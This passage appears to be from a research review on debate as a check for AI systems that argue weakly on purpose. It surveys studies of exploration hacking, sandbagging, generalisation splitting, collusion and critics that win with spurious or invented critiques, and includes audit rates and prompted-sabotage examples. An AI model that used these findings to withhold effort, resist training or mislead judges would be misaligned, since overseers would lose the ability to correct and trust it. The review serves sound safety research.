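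Exploration is also needed after deployment. In the sketch, a version of the model trained as a checker debates each finished research paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repetition protects well against random mistakes, but it would not help if every copy of the checker withheld the same objection.

### Whether the model must know it is in training

A natural objection is that this is too hard for a model. To exploration hack in the full sense, a model must recognise that it is in training, understand that its outputs will change its weights, work out which outputs to avoid, and then almost never produce them. In a run of 1,000 groups of eight replies, it would have to produce such an output less than about once in 11,500 replies to have an even chance of avoiding them throughout.

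Brown and colleagues reject the first part of the objection. They argue that underperformance can persist even if the model is unaware of training and does not reason strategically, because ordinary flaws in the training setup can cause any of the five stages to fail. A model might underperform because it is playing a character that lacks the ability, or because an engineer trained it to hide the ability. Awareness would still help, since the model could choose a strategy that is easy to execute or hold back only when it matters.

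If a developer corrects a bad reward rule and the model keeps arguing one side weakly, the model may have a goal of its own, or it may now produce strong arguments too rarely for the new reward to reinforce them. Because the second explanation doesn't require scheming, persistent weak arguing is weaker evidence that the model is a schemer.

*Exploration Hacking* provides some direct evidence on deliberate exploration hacking from an audit of frontier models. The researchers varied how much help the system prompt gave. In the minimal condition, they told the model only that it was undergoing reinforcement learning and how scores would change its weights. In the partial condition, they added that it had control over its exploration and should think about the implications. In the full condition, they also told it to underperform on certain topics to protect its values.

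The models answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and virology. In a separate task, they took on a persona hostile to AI safety measures and chose the best of four programs for detecting harmful content. Another language model applied the grading prompt mentioned earlier. It classified underperforming to avoid a weight update as exploration hacking, and underperforming out of concern about harm as sandbagging.

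Another experiment used a neutral system prompt and put the information in files the model could discover. It tested 12 models, with 20 trials per model in each condition.

| Average rate of exploration hacking | Minimal | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous-knowledge questions (WMDP) | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
| Virology questions (VCT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Choosing a content classifier, with the persona | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
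| Virology questions, with information in files | 17.9% | 18.8% | 23.3% |

The rates in the full condition of the first three rows partly measure obedience, because the prompt told the models to underperform. Some of Gemini 3.0 Pro's high scores also came from explicit role-play. The file experiment is more worrying, since even its minimal condition produced an average rate of 17.9%. However, Claude Sonnet 4 (80%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (40%) account for more than half of the cases across the 12 models.

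Many models reasoned about the strategy without acting on it. When the files contained full information, Claude Opus 4.5 read them in 65% of trials and reasoned strategically in 45%, but deliberately underperformed to avoid an update in only 5%. The paper concludes that the strategy is limited mainly by models' tendency to act on it, not their ability to reason about it. Models could also fail to carry out the strategy after deciding on it. In one published transcript, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to avoid reinforcing its knowledge of virology but then gave the correct answer.

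These rates are too low for consistency alone to defeat GRPO. The highest rate the paper reports for a single model in the file experiment is 85%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with full information. If a policy held back in 85% of its replies, independently each time, 73% of groups of eight replies would contain at least one where it did not hold back. Training could reinforce that reply if it received a higher reward, though a failure at a later stage could still keep the habit from being trained away.

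The audit did not train the models on their answers, so it did not test whether any of them could keep answering badly on purpose under training. It also relied on models stating their motives in their reasoning, so it would miss a model that concealed them. It did not ask the models to argue against a claim, either. A safety-trained model has an obvious reason to answer badly about dangerous biology, but it may not have one in a debate about a software release. The audit's rates also may not hold for the stronger models released since.

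## How evenly language models argue the sides they are assigned

A developer can prompt a model to argue each side of a question without training it to debate, then see which argument persuades a judge. Such experiments can show how evenly matched the two sides are before training, but not whether weak arguing would persist through training, because the model's weights never change.

### Arguing for and against a prior belief

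*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. The study started with 300 subjective questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a personal trainer should claim extra certifications when a client asks, and 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

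Carro and colleagues asked each of four models every question five times and took the most common answer as that model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that even one model answered inconsistently, which left 145. Consistency is a sensible minimum test, but a model might give the same answer every time because its training made that answer the safe one. The researchers describe their method as relatively weak.

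The four debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, in one of two formats:

- In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's speech for the current round. Each pair of models argued both positions, and the judge read the arguments in both orders.
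- In sequential debates, the first debater chose a position and the second had to take the other one. The second debater read each of the first's speeches before replying.

The researchers scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, under which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. In both formats, all four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own beliefs than when they argued against them. The paper plots these ratings without giving the numbers, so the gap between them can only be estimated. In the sequential debates, o3 rated about 100 points above Claude Sonnet 4 overall, but the two were nearly level when both argued for what they believed. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore lost much more than o3 by arguing against its beliefs. The gap was also fairly small for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest debaters, so it did not simply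 shrink as models became more persuasive.

However, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have caused much of this gap. On a given question, it chose the same position in about 85% of debates, regardless of which model argued for that position. If the judge already favors the view that the trainer should tell the truth, as the debaters probably do too, that side will usually win.

Suppose a debater's belief matches the judge's preferred position on 80% of questions, an invented figure, and the judge picks its preferred position 85% of the time. The side that matches the debater's belief then wins

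0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71,

or 71% of debates, even if the debater argues both sides equally well.

Having each model argue both positions makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't show whether a model argues better for what it believes, because the position it believes may be easier to defend. A better comparison would have two models that disagree on a question argue for the same answer. If the model that believes the answer is consistently more persuasive, the answer itself cannot be the reason, but a general difference in debating skill could still be. To balance that out, the researchers would have to include questions where the first model believes the assigned answer and questions where the second does.

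Speaking order in the sequential debates could also exaggerate the disadvantage of arguing against a belief. Before choosing a side, the first debater read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with its belief, and it often switched to that judge's supposed view. The actual judge, which was instructed to be objective, favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. First speakers were therefore often arguing against their beliefs from the less favourable position. The gap also appeared in simultaneous debates, which avoid this problem.

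The models rarely abandoned their beliefs when the prompt did not describe the judge. A developer who measures only a model's beliefs could therefore misidentify the side it favours when the prompt does describe the judge.

### Ratings of quality point the other way

Carro and colleagues also had a different model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments written by a single model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It preferred the argument against the belief on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Arguments against a belief were also slightly more aggressive towards the opponent.

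So the position that won more debates had the lower-rated arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more mental effort and can produce longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems. A simpler explanation is that the debate judge was influenced by its own opinion on the question, while GPT-5-chat was told to rate specific qualities of the writing. GPT-5-chat may have had its own biases.

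These ratings are some evidence that models don't generally put less work into positions they reject. They are weaker evidence against selective withholding, because a reply about variable names could score well on all three qualities while omitting the crash.

### Telling one side to argue badly

In *Bias in the Mirror*, unlike in those experiments, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) told one debater to hold back. In a setup close to the check, two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a statement, and a third copy rated its agreement with the statement from −10 to 10 before and after reading the debate. Many of the statements came from the Political Compass, an online test of political opinions. The researchers added others about misinformation and some nonsensical ones, such as the claim that drawing circles is healthier than drawing triangles.

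In "fair" debates, both copies argued normally. In "biased" debates, the copy defending the model's original opinion was told to act as a poor debater. The table gives the average change in the third copy's rating for five of the models, next to the ordinary variation when a model answered the same question repeatedly.

| Model | Ordinary variation (standard deviation) | Change after a fair debate | Change after a biased debate |
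|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 1.99 | 3.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.18 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Mistral Large's opinion changed more than twice as much when one side was weakened. Weakening a side made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen2 72B's opinion hardly changed after either kind of debate. If a judge's opinion barely changes whatever it reads, a developer cannot use its verdicts to find out whether one side argued weakly.

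These figures measure the size of the change in opinion, not the quality of either argument, and fair debates often strengthened the model's original view instead of weakening it. A larger change after a biased debate therefore does not necessarily mean that the stronger side persuaded the judge more often. The paper also prints identical figures for these five models in its overall results and in its results for political questions alone, which suggests a copying error in one of the two tables.

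The weak arguments could be crude. In one published example, the model first rated its agreement at −8 with the statement that a company's only social responsibility should be to make a profit for its shareholders. The copy arguing against the statement then said that companies should care about "people, the planet, and... um, other stuff too." The copy arguing for it spoke fluently, and the third copy's rating rose to −2.

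Rennard and colleagues found that biased debates affected people less, apparently because the weakness was so obvious, so they left these debates out of their main test with 20 human participants. The weakness would not be obvious if a model held back only the decisive objection.

### Whether judges respond to the opposing side

The check depends on a judge that changes its verdict when it reads a good opposing argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested whether people and language models do this, using 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and judges answered before and after reading the arguments.

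People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while the accuracy of a separate group that heard a single consultant fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started about ten points lower, however, so it had more room to improve. The two groups finished about nine points apart, a smaller difference than the 16-point rise suggests.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could have been due to chance (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates. A developer's judge may lack that knowledge when it reviews code or research it has never seen.

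The researchers also gave some judges a true or false general belief about the topic before they read anything. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, average accuracy barely changed because it rose in one group and fell in the other.

| Claude Sonnet 4's initial belief | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

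The consultant argued for the true statement in half of the sessions and the false one in the other half. When it argued alone, it drew judges away from whatever they had believed. When both sides argued, judges kept their original beliefs or held them slightly more strongly. The opposing argument stopped well-informed judges from accepting the consultant's false claims, but it also kept badly informed judges from giving up their false beliefs.

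Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception among the AI judges. When given false beliefs, it improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate. The instructions may also have confused the judges, who had to answer from an assigned perspective but also revise it if they read strong enough reasons.

A judge like Claude Sonnet 4 in this experiment creates a problem for the check even if the policy tries equally hard on both sides. If the judge leans strongly towards calling a release safe from the start, a strong reply about the crash may barely affect its verdict. The claim then passes, and a developer could wrongly attribute this to a weak opposing argument instead of the judge's initial leaning.

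The researchers also required each debater to reason consistently with its assigned side. They worried that, because Claude Opus 4.5's training encourages it to be truthful, both debaters might drift towards the same position and express it in different words. The requirement is sensible for an experiment on judges, but the results do not show how well the model would have opposed itself without it.

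### People who argue an assigned side

Competitive debaters also have to argue positions they may not hold. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 of them at four international tournaments, which assigned sides at random and allowed 15 minutes for preparation. Before the assignment, the debaters who would support a motion and those who would oppose it had the same beliefs about relevant facts. After preparing, supporters gave answers about seven percentage points more favourable to the motion than their opponents did. They could also list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other.

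Being assigned a side therefore changed what people believed. If something similar happens in language models, a researcher who measures a model's beliefs only after it has started arguing may mistake a belief produced by the assignment for one the model already held. Carro and colleagues avoided this by measuring beliefs first.

Debaters whose prior beliefs matched their assigned side received slightly higher scores from the tournament judges. The effect was statistically weak (p < 0.10), and Schwardmann and colleagues call it "only indicative". The debaters were skilled and badly wanted to win whichever side they had. The results suggest that a strong incentive to win can make prior belief fairly unimportant, but they offer little evidence about a debater who would prefer to lose.

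In research on devil's advocates, the audience's opinion of the speaker can matter as much as the argument. In a jury-style experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, described in Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018), participants considered how much compensation to award. Some read a dissenting argument from a person who seemed to believe it, while others read the same argument from a person the experimenter had asked to play devil's advocate.

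Because the words were identical, neither skill nor effort could explain a difference in the participants' reactions. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that in earlier work a devil's advocate seemed to make people defend their original view instead of thinking more widely. Their own experiment measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. According to a summary of this research by the writer Varol (2018), only genuine dissent improved them.

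A judge who knows that a policy had to write the opposing argument may discount that argument, even if the policy did its best. It is unclear whether language models do this when they judge. A developer can reduce the risk by telling the judge that both arguments come from assigned debaters, or by not mentioning the assignment.

### Why these gaps do not show intent

None of these experiments shows that a model deliberately argued badly for reasons of its own. To show that, a researcher would need evidence that the model could have written a stronger argument and that it held back because it wanted a particular verdict.

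Carro and colleagues found a difference in persuasiveness, but they did not test whether the models could have made better arguments. Rennard and colleagues got models to argue badly by telling them to, so the result shows that the models followed instructions. The October 2026 study measured how judges reacted and did not compare the model's effort on the two sides.

Carro and colleagues used subjective questions, which have no known right answers. This also makes it impossible to check the most innocent explanation, that the model's favoured side won because it was true and the weaker argument was for a false claim.

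### Separating truth from preference

A better experiment would use claims that the researcher knows to be true or false, and would vary their truth independently of the model's preference. The researcher first asks the model repeatedly which answer it prefers, then sorts the claims into four groups by whether they are true and whether the model favours them. The model argues for every claim, and the same separate opponent argues against it each time.

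Using a separate opponent keeps the model's own weak replies from inflating the results for its favoured claims.

Suppose the judge accepts the model's claims at these invented rates:

| | Favoured by the model | Disfavoured by the model | Effect of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 72% | 60% | 12 points |
| False claims | 48% | 36% | 12 points |
| Effect of truth | 24 points | 24 points | |

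Truth accounts for 24 points and the model's preference for 12, and neither effect depends on the other. A researcher who tested only true claims that the model favours and false claims that it doesn't would find a gap of 72 − 36 = 36 points and couldn't tell how much of it came from each cause. This mistake is easy to make with a capable model, because it will usually favour the true answer.

The experiment also needs to be reasonably large. With 100 independent debates in each group, the 12-point effect has a standard error of about 4.8 points. The result would probably not be due to chance, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 21 points.

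All four rates are worth reporting because an average could hide the most dangerous case, in which a policy argues for a true claim it disfavours. In the software example, this happens when the policy favours the release but has to argue, correctly, that it is unsafe. If the policy held back only on such claims, their rate might fall to 40% while the other three stayed the same. The effect of preference would then be 32 points for true claims and 12 for false ones, and the average of 22 would hide how badly the policy argued when its objection was correct.

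### Separating lack of skill from lack of effort

The 12 points in the original example could also arise if the model tried equally hard on both sides but was worse at arguing for conclusions it disfavours. Its earlier training may have given it plenty of practice at explaining why code works and very little at attacking code it considers sound.

The questions themselves could also produce this pattern. A model is most likely to favour a false answer when there are plausible arguments for it. On those questions, the true claim will be harder to defend and the false one easier, so the results would look the same even if the model's preference had no effect. A researcher can check by having another model of similar ability, without the same preferences, argue the same claims. If its rate also falls from 72% to 60% between the two groups of true claims, the first model's preference is probably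 not the cause.

To test whether a model argues a side weakly because it lacks skill, a researcher can keep the model, the claim and the assigned side the same, and change only what the model stands to gain. Suppose a model wants its change to a piece of software released, and argues poorly when assigned to say the change is unsafe. In half of the debates, the prompt could say that rejecting the change would allow the release of another version that the model prefers. A strong argument against the change would then help the model get what it wants.

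If the judge's acceptance rate for these arguments rises from 60% to 72%, the model had the skill all along, and its performance depended on the stakes. This would not prove that it planned to argue weakly, since changing the prompt can affect a model's writing in other ways, but its private reasoning might help settle the question. If the rate stays at 60%, lack of skill becomes more likely, although the model may not have believed the prompt or may have held back for another reason. The researcher could then fine-tune the model on a few strong arguments. Quick improvement would suggest that it had been withholding its ability.

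## Experiments that train one model on both sides of a debate

Researchers can only find out whether zero-sum rewards train a model out of arguing weakly by training one with those rewards and watching how its arguments change. Several groups have done this with a single model arguing both sides. Two of them also made the model perform badly at the start to see whether training would undo it.

### Early self-play with assigned sides

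Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training a model to win debates can make its judge more accurate. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to argue about short stories that the judge could not read. For each question, one copy defended the correct answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. At each turn, the researchers sampled two speeches for the same side, estimated which would leave the judge more confident in that side, and trained the model to prefer it. They collected these comparisons from both sides of 1,252 questions, so the model practiced defending wrong answers as much as right ones.

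The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters than with the same model before training. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the stories. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted 70% fewer, although that decrease was barely significant.

Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since the judge did just as well with single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply to the other, as with two-turn debates. This fits the small gap between double consultancy and full debate. It is also mildly encouraging for the simplest form of the check, which has no rebuttals either.

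Judge accuracy is a poor measure of effort, though, because when one side is false by design, the judge also becomes more accurate if the model argues worse for that side. The trained debater beat earlier versions of itself when the models swapped sides on every question, so its arguments had not simply gotten worse. But a win rate that combines both sides doesn't show whether the model improved equally on each.

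### Zero-sum rewards with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues trained a much stronger model with rewards r and 1 − r. They compared debate with the judge-only training described earlier, and with a run in which the reward came from the answer key. The answer-key run gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge's verdicts could achieve.

| Training method | Number of runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
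|---|---|---|
| Judge sees only the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key sets the reward | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The gain is small. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

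They give more weight to what happened after the peak. Accuracy fell in the judge-only runs but held up under debate, where the judge's verdicts kept tracking correctness for much longer. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so avoiding the collapse probably matters more than the two points.

The researchers matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training to see whether both roles were still learning. Solvers kept improving until about 40% of the way through, and critics until about 25%. The researchers found no clear sign of the cycle Irving and colleagues feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies.

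The critic stopped improving so early that it might look as if it was holding back. To investigate, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, against fixed solutions, this time using the answer key. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for giving the correct verdict itself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or changed its verdict too rarely.

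A critic that is able to find errors and has every incentive to report them can still show little improvement because the judge doesn't respond to them. Anyone who looked only at the critic's reward could mistake this for sandbagging.

### Overriding an instruction to mislead

The same researchers then tried to sabotage the debate. They prompted the solver to give a wrong final answer and, in some runs, the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. The judge kept its normal prompt. With the standard judge, they trained a sabotaged solver alone and a sabotaged solver against a normal critic. They repeated both runs with a weakened judge, which had no private reasoning and had to keep its visible response under fifty words. With that judge, they also sabotaged both roles at once.

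Accuracy started much lower than usual, then recovered to a similar peak in every setup. At first, the solver made unexplained leaps and gave answers that its own working did not support. Sometimes it wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By late in training, its solutions were indistinguishable from those of a solver with the normal prompt. Kenton and colleagues think that ignoring the prompt and solving the problem was the easier way to win.

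The solver also recovered without an opponent. In the judge-only run with the weakened judge, it learned to disregard the prompt after about 20% of the training steps, then began to exploit the judge. Ordinary reward from a judge was therefore enough to overcome the instruction. Debate's main advantage was that only the debate runs kept the judge reliable afterwards.

The matched-strength check depends more on the critic, whose results are harder to interpret because its prompt conflicted with its reward on only some of the problems.

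| Solver's answer | What the prompt told the critic to do | What a reward of 1 − r pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Persuade the judge that it is right | Persuading the judge that it is wrong |
| Right | Persuade the judge that it is wrong | Persuading the judge that it is wrong |

When the solution was right, the reward encouraged the misconduct requested in the prompt. With the weakened judge, training did not stop the critic from inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing. The judge accepted many of these critiques and became less reliable than in debates with normal prompts.

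When the solution was wrong, the critic was prompted to let a false claim pass, which is close to arguing weakly on purpose. Here the reward did oppose the prompt. But the published curves track reward, the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy, and none isolates how well the critic attacked wrong solutions. The solver's recovery doesn't show this either, because a solver with no critic also recovered.

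Kenton and colleagues call prompted misalignment a relatively mild stress test. In their commentary on the paper, they add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could easily collude. They plan to start debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude. This is reasonable if developers can tell when a model has passed that point, which the check was partly supposed to help them do.

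### An instruction that covers only one topic

The sabotage prompt applied to every problem. A model that favours a side would presumably argue weakly on a few claims and normally on the rest, so instructing a model to underperform on only one topic would be a closer test.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on both sides of debates about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They first fine-tuned the model to answer every question wrongly, with convincing reasoning and no hint that the error was deliberate. Then they trained it by self-play, using the same weights for a proposer and a critic. The proposer stated and defended an answer, the critic replied and gave its own preferred answer, and a judge assigned zero-sum rewards. In longer debates, the proposer and critic took further turns and could change their answers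 or agree.

Throughout this training, the debaters were prompted to answer "A" to every health question and all other questions normally. In some runs this was a direct order, and in others it was part of playing a covertly misaligned AI. Health questions made up about 14% of the training data, or about 18 of the 128 debates in each batch.

The other questions test whether the training works at all. If accuracy recovered on neither group, the training would be at fault. If it recovered only on the other questions, that would suggest the model was resisting training on the health questions.

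Accuracy on the other questions climbed back towards the original model's level. Accuracy on health questions recovered much more slowly. Longer debates reduced recovery slightly on the other questions and more on health questions.

The debaters agreed with each other less often on health questions than on the rest, which is good evidence against the simplest kind of collusion, where both settle on "A". Successful exploration hacking of that kind could have produced a similar result, because each extra turn would give the debaters another chance to settle on "A" together. These debaters were hardly subtle enough to argue over trivia while both left out the decisive fact, though the lower agreement rate alone would not rule that out.

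The debaters were bad at sandbagging. Brown and colleagues had a language model label features of the debates without telling it about the instruction, then compared the labels with the rewards. The debaters often gave away their reason for choosing a wrong answer, and the judges penalised them for it. Choosing the wrong answer that the instruction demanded was associated with a larger penalty than choosing another wrong answer. The debaters also followed the instruction less as training went on. The policy went through four of the five stages described earlier (opportunity, slip, lost reward and update), leaving only generalisation.

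The researchers varied the share of health questions in training and whether the instruction was present. If the updates were failing to generalise, that share should matter a great deal with the instruction and stop mattering without it.

| Share of health questions in training | Recovery on health questions with the instruction | Recovery on health questions without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Very small | Almost as good as on other questions |
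| About 14% | Slow | As good as on other questions |
| 50% | Same rate as on other questions | As good as on other questions |

The 50% result is the most informative because the debaters recovered as quickly on health as they did elsewhere, even though the prompt still told them to sandbag on health. An effective sandbagging strategy should have made recovery slower on health than elsewhere. However, recovery was similarly slow in both groups, which is a drawback of the balanced mixture.

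### Generalisation splitting

Brown and colleagues call this effect generalisation splitting. Normally, a model that learns to answer history questions correctly also improves on health questions. Generalisation splitting occurs when the model does something on only one group of questions, and this stops what it learns on the other group from carrying over.

The paper's informal explanation is that the model begins its reasoning on a health question by thinking about how to underperform, and everything it writes afterwards follows from that opening. On this account, the model has practised answering correctly only in texts that began differently, so the improvement it gained from other questions doesn't carry over to health questions.

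The effect did not appear when the researchers had the debaters write a haiku before answering health questions. They suspect that the extra step has to be relevant to the answer, as planning to sandbag is. They also compare their result with Anthropic's earlier work on "sleeper agents", models whose bad behaviour appears only after a trigger and survives safety training that never includes the trigger. The difference is that here a prompt alone produced the effect, and removing the prompt ended it.

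The researchers admit that they don't fully understand the mechanism and that another explanation may turn out to be better. They had also first trained the model to answer wrongly on everything, so the experiment measured how fast it relearned to answer correctly on each topic. It did not test whether a competent debater would keep withholding arguments.

Even so, generalisation splitting would be a problem for the check, because practice at opposing neutral claims might not make a policy a more forthright critic of software releases. If the policy begins its private reasoning about releases by considering how to get them approved, that practice may have little effect on its replies about them. This could happen even if the policy hid its intentions poorly and sometimes slipped.

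Training on more claims about releases would help only if the developer already knew that releases were the problem. Brown and colleagues make the same point about their balanced mixture, which they don't regard as a realistic countermeasure because they had chosen the topic themselves.

Generalisation splitting might also explain why the sabotage prompt used by Kenton and colleagues was so easy to override. Every problem in those runs included the prompt, so improvement never had to spread from unaffected problems to affected ones. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also differed in their models, judges, tasks and training methods.

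The effect of debate length is harder to reconcile. When Kenton and colleagues let the solver answer the critic, the weakened judge became more reliable and the solver's accuracy held up better, but nothing changed with the standard judge. Their debaters were not sandbagging on a particular topic, and the extra turn gave the weakened judge more information. In the health experiment, the judge had little effect on recovery, so extra turns had less to fix and mostly added text between the start of the debate and its reward.

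### A trained-in habit under weak judges

An instruction in a prompt is repeated in every debate. Preferences from earlier training are instead stored in the weights, and the judge may be too weak to notice their effects. Brown and colleagues tested this case in a separate, simpler experiment.

A fixed model answered MMLU questions and lied on a random half of them. The researchers trained only the critic, Llama 3.1 8B, which said whether it agreed with each answer. Before this training, they had made the critic into a model organism that deferred to the fixed model on health questions but judged other answers normally. They did this by prompting it to be uncritical about health, collecting its outputs, and fine-tuning it on them without the prompt. They took the general approach from *Exploration Hacking*, but did not train their critic to reason about being evaluated.

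The experiment used only questions that the critic could answer correctly by itself, so when the critic accepted a lie about health, the cause was probably not an inability to answer the question.

The critic received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, except when it accepted a lie on a health question. In that case it received 0 with probability c and 1 otherwise. A low c imitates a judge that usually fails to notice when the critic accepts a false claim.

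| Chance of a penalty for accepting a lie (c) | Average reward for accepting it | Average loss compared with exposing it | Standard deviation of the reward for accepting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Exposing the lie is the best policy under all of these judges, but the weaker judges give a weaker training signal. When c is 0.1, nine out of ten accepted lies receive as much reward as an exposed one. The critic could not do well by disagreeing with everything, because half of the answers were true.

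The original model exposed 56% of lies about health, but only 8% after the fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned model for 6,380 steps under each judge, alongside a control without that fine-tuning.

Even with the perfect judge, training corrected the habit slowly. In the last three measurements, the critic exposed about 58%, 64% and 74% of the lies, and it was still improving when training stopped. Each measurement used about 54 questions, so any one could be off by around 12 points, but the upward trend is clear. The critic had passed the original model's 56%, which means the habit was fading, but it was still well below the control, which had never acquired the habit and had levelled off near 90% long before.

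The gap between the critic and the control grew steadily as the judges got weaker. Two language models used as judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.3 70B, gave slightly worse results than artificial judges that caught the same share of lies. Brown and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that real judges repeat the same mistakes, which gives the critic a stable set of lies it can safely accept.

Lowering c weakens the average penalty and, in most of these comparisons, also makes the reward noisier, so the experiment can't show which change slowed learning. The researchers suspect the weaker penalty. In ongoing follow-up work, they removed the noise by using an evaluator that never penalises certain fixed inputs, and recovery was again delayed.

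The researchers used NGRPO, a variant of GRPO that discourages the outputs in a group when all of them are wrong. Standard GRPO does not do this, so ordinary training might do worse.

The experiment provides more evidence about judges than about zero-sum rewards, because the critic was rewarded for a correct verdict and was free to agree. Under a zero-sum reward of 1 − r, the critic would also gain by persuading the judge to reject true answers.

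### Opponents that win by misleading the judge

Zero-sum training can also fail in the opposite direction, by producing an opponent that argues hard but dishonestly. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model by self-play on competition mathematics, without instructing it to misbehave. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct ones with what the researchers call "spurious critiques", emphatic denunciations that identified no real error. When the critic spoke last, it sometimes called a solution correct at first and then condemned it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

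Brown and colleagues point out that weaker judges fell for spurious critiques and that extra rounds of debate lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues note that the model had almost mastered these problems in both roles before training began, so it had little left to learn about mathematics and perhaps more to gain from learning about the judge.

The danger remained on harder problems. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limits and the critic came to win almost every debate, the solver's accuracy collapsed. One likely reason is that when the judge rejects nearly every solution, r is close to 0 whether the solution is right or wrong, so the solver's reward depends little on being right.

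The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. The word limits kept the solver's accuracy stable, but they did not make the critic honest. It still used bold type and capital letters and told the judge to reject the solution for its "catastrophic" flaws. Against the weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the question.

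Kenton and colleagues now think debate training will lead players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also lists this exploitation as an open challenge. Word limits are a crude restriction. A critic can use one sentence to name an input that crashes a program, but it may need a page to explain a flaw that appears only when two processes run in a particular order. A short limit would make an honest critic look weak on the second flaw.

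How much this matters depends on what the developer wants from the debate. Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer when they deploy the model. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, as long as the solver improves. The matched-strength check can't accept a lying critic, because it uses the opposing argument as evidence about a particular claim. If a trained critic can bring r down to 0.4 for safe and unsafe releases alike, then every release fails at a threshold of 0.7. No unsafe release passes, but the check is useless, and a developer might respond by lowering the threshold.

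Such behaviour may have causes other than shared weights. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used separate copies of a model for the two roles. One copy broke a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimated the probability that each was true. Training led the models to exploit weaknesses in these estimates or to settle into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training finds. But their model had only a billion parameters, so it is hard to rule out lack of ability as the cause.

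### Whether the opponent needs training at all

If training makes a critic dishonest, a developer could leave it untrained. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this idea without updating any weights. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then imitated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting solutions with a critic generally produced more accurate ones than selecting on the judge's opinion alone. Using the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference.

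This conflicts with the preliminary finding of Kenton and colleagues that a frozen critic was no better than none, from which they conclude that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. The results may differ because the solver had more time to adapt in one case than in the other. Over thousands of updates, a solver can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss, but selecting the best of a few dozen solutions gives it little chance to do so. Arcadia Alignment says that harder questions or stronger optimisation of the solver might reveal a benefit. Its main results also rest on only 28 questions, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

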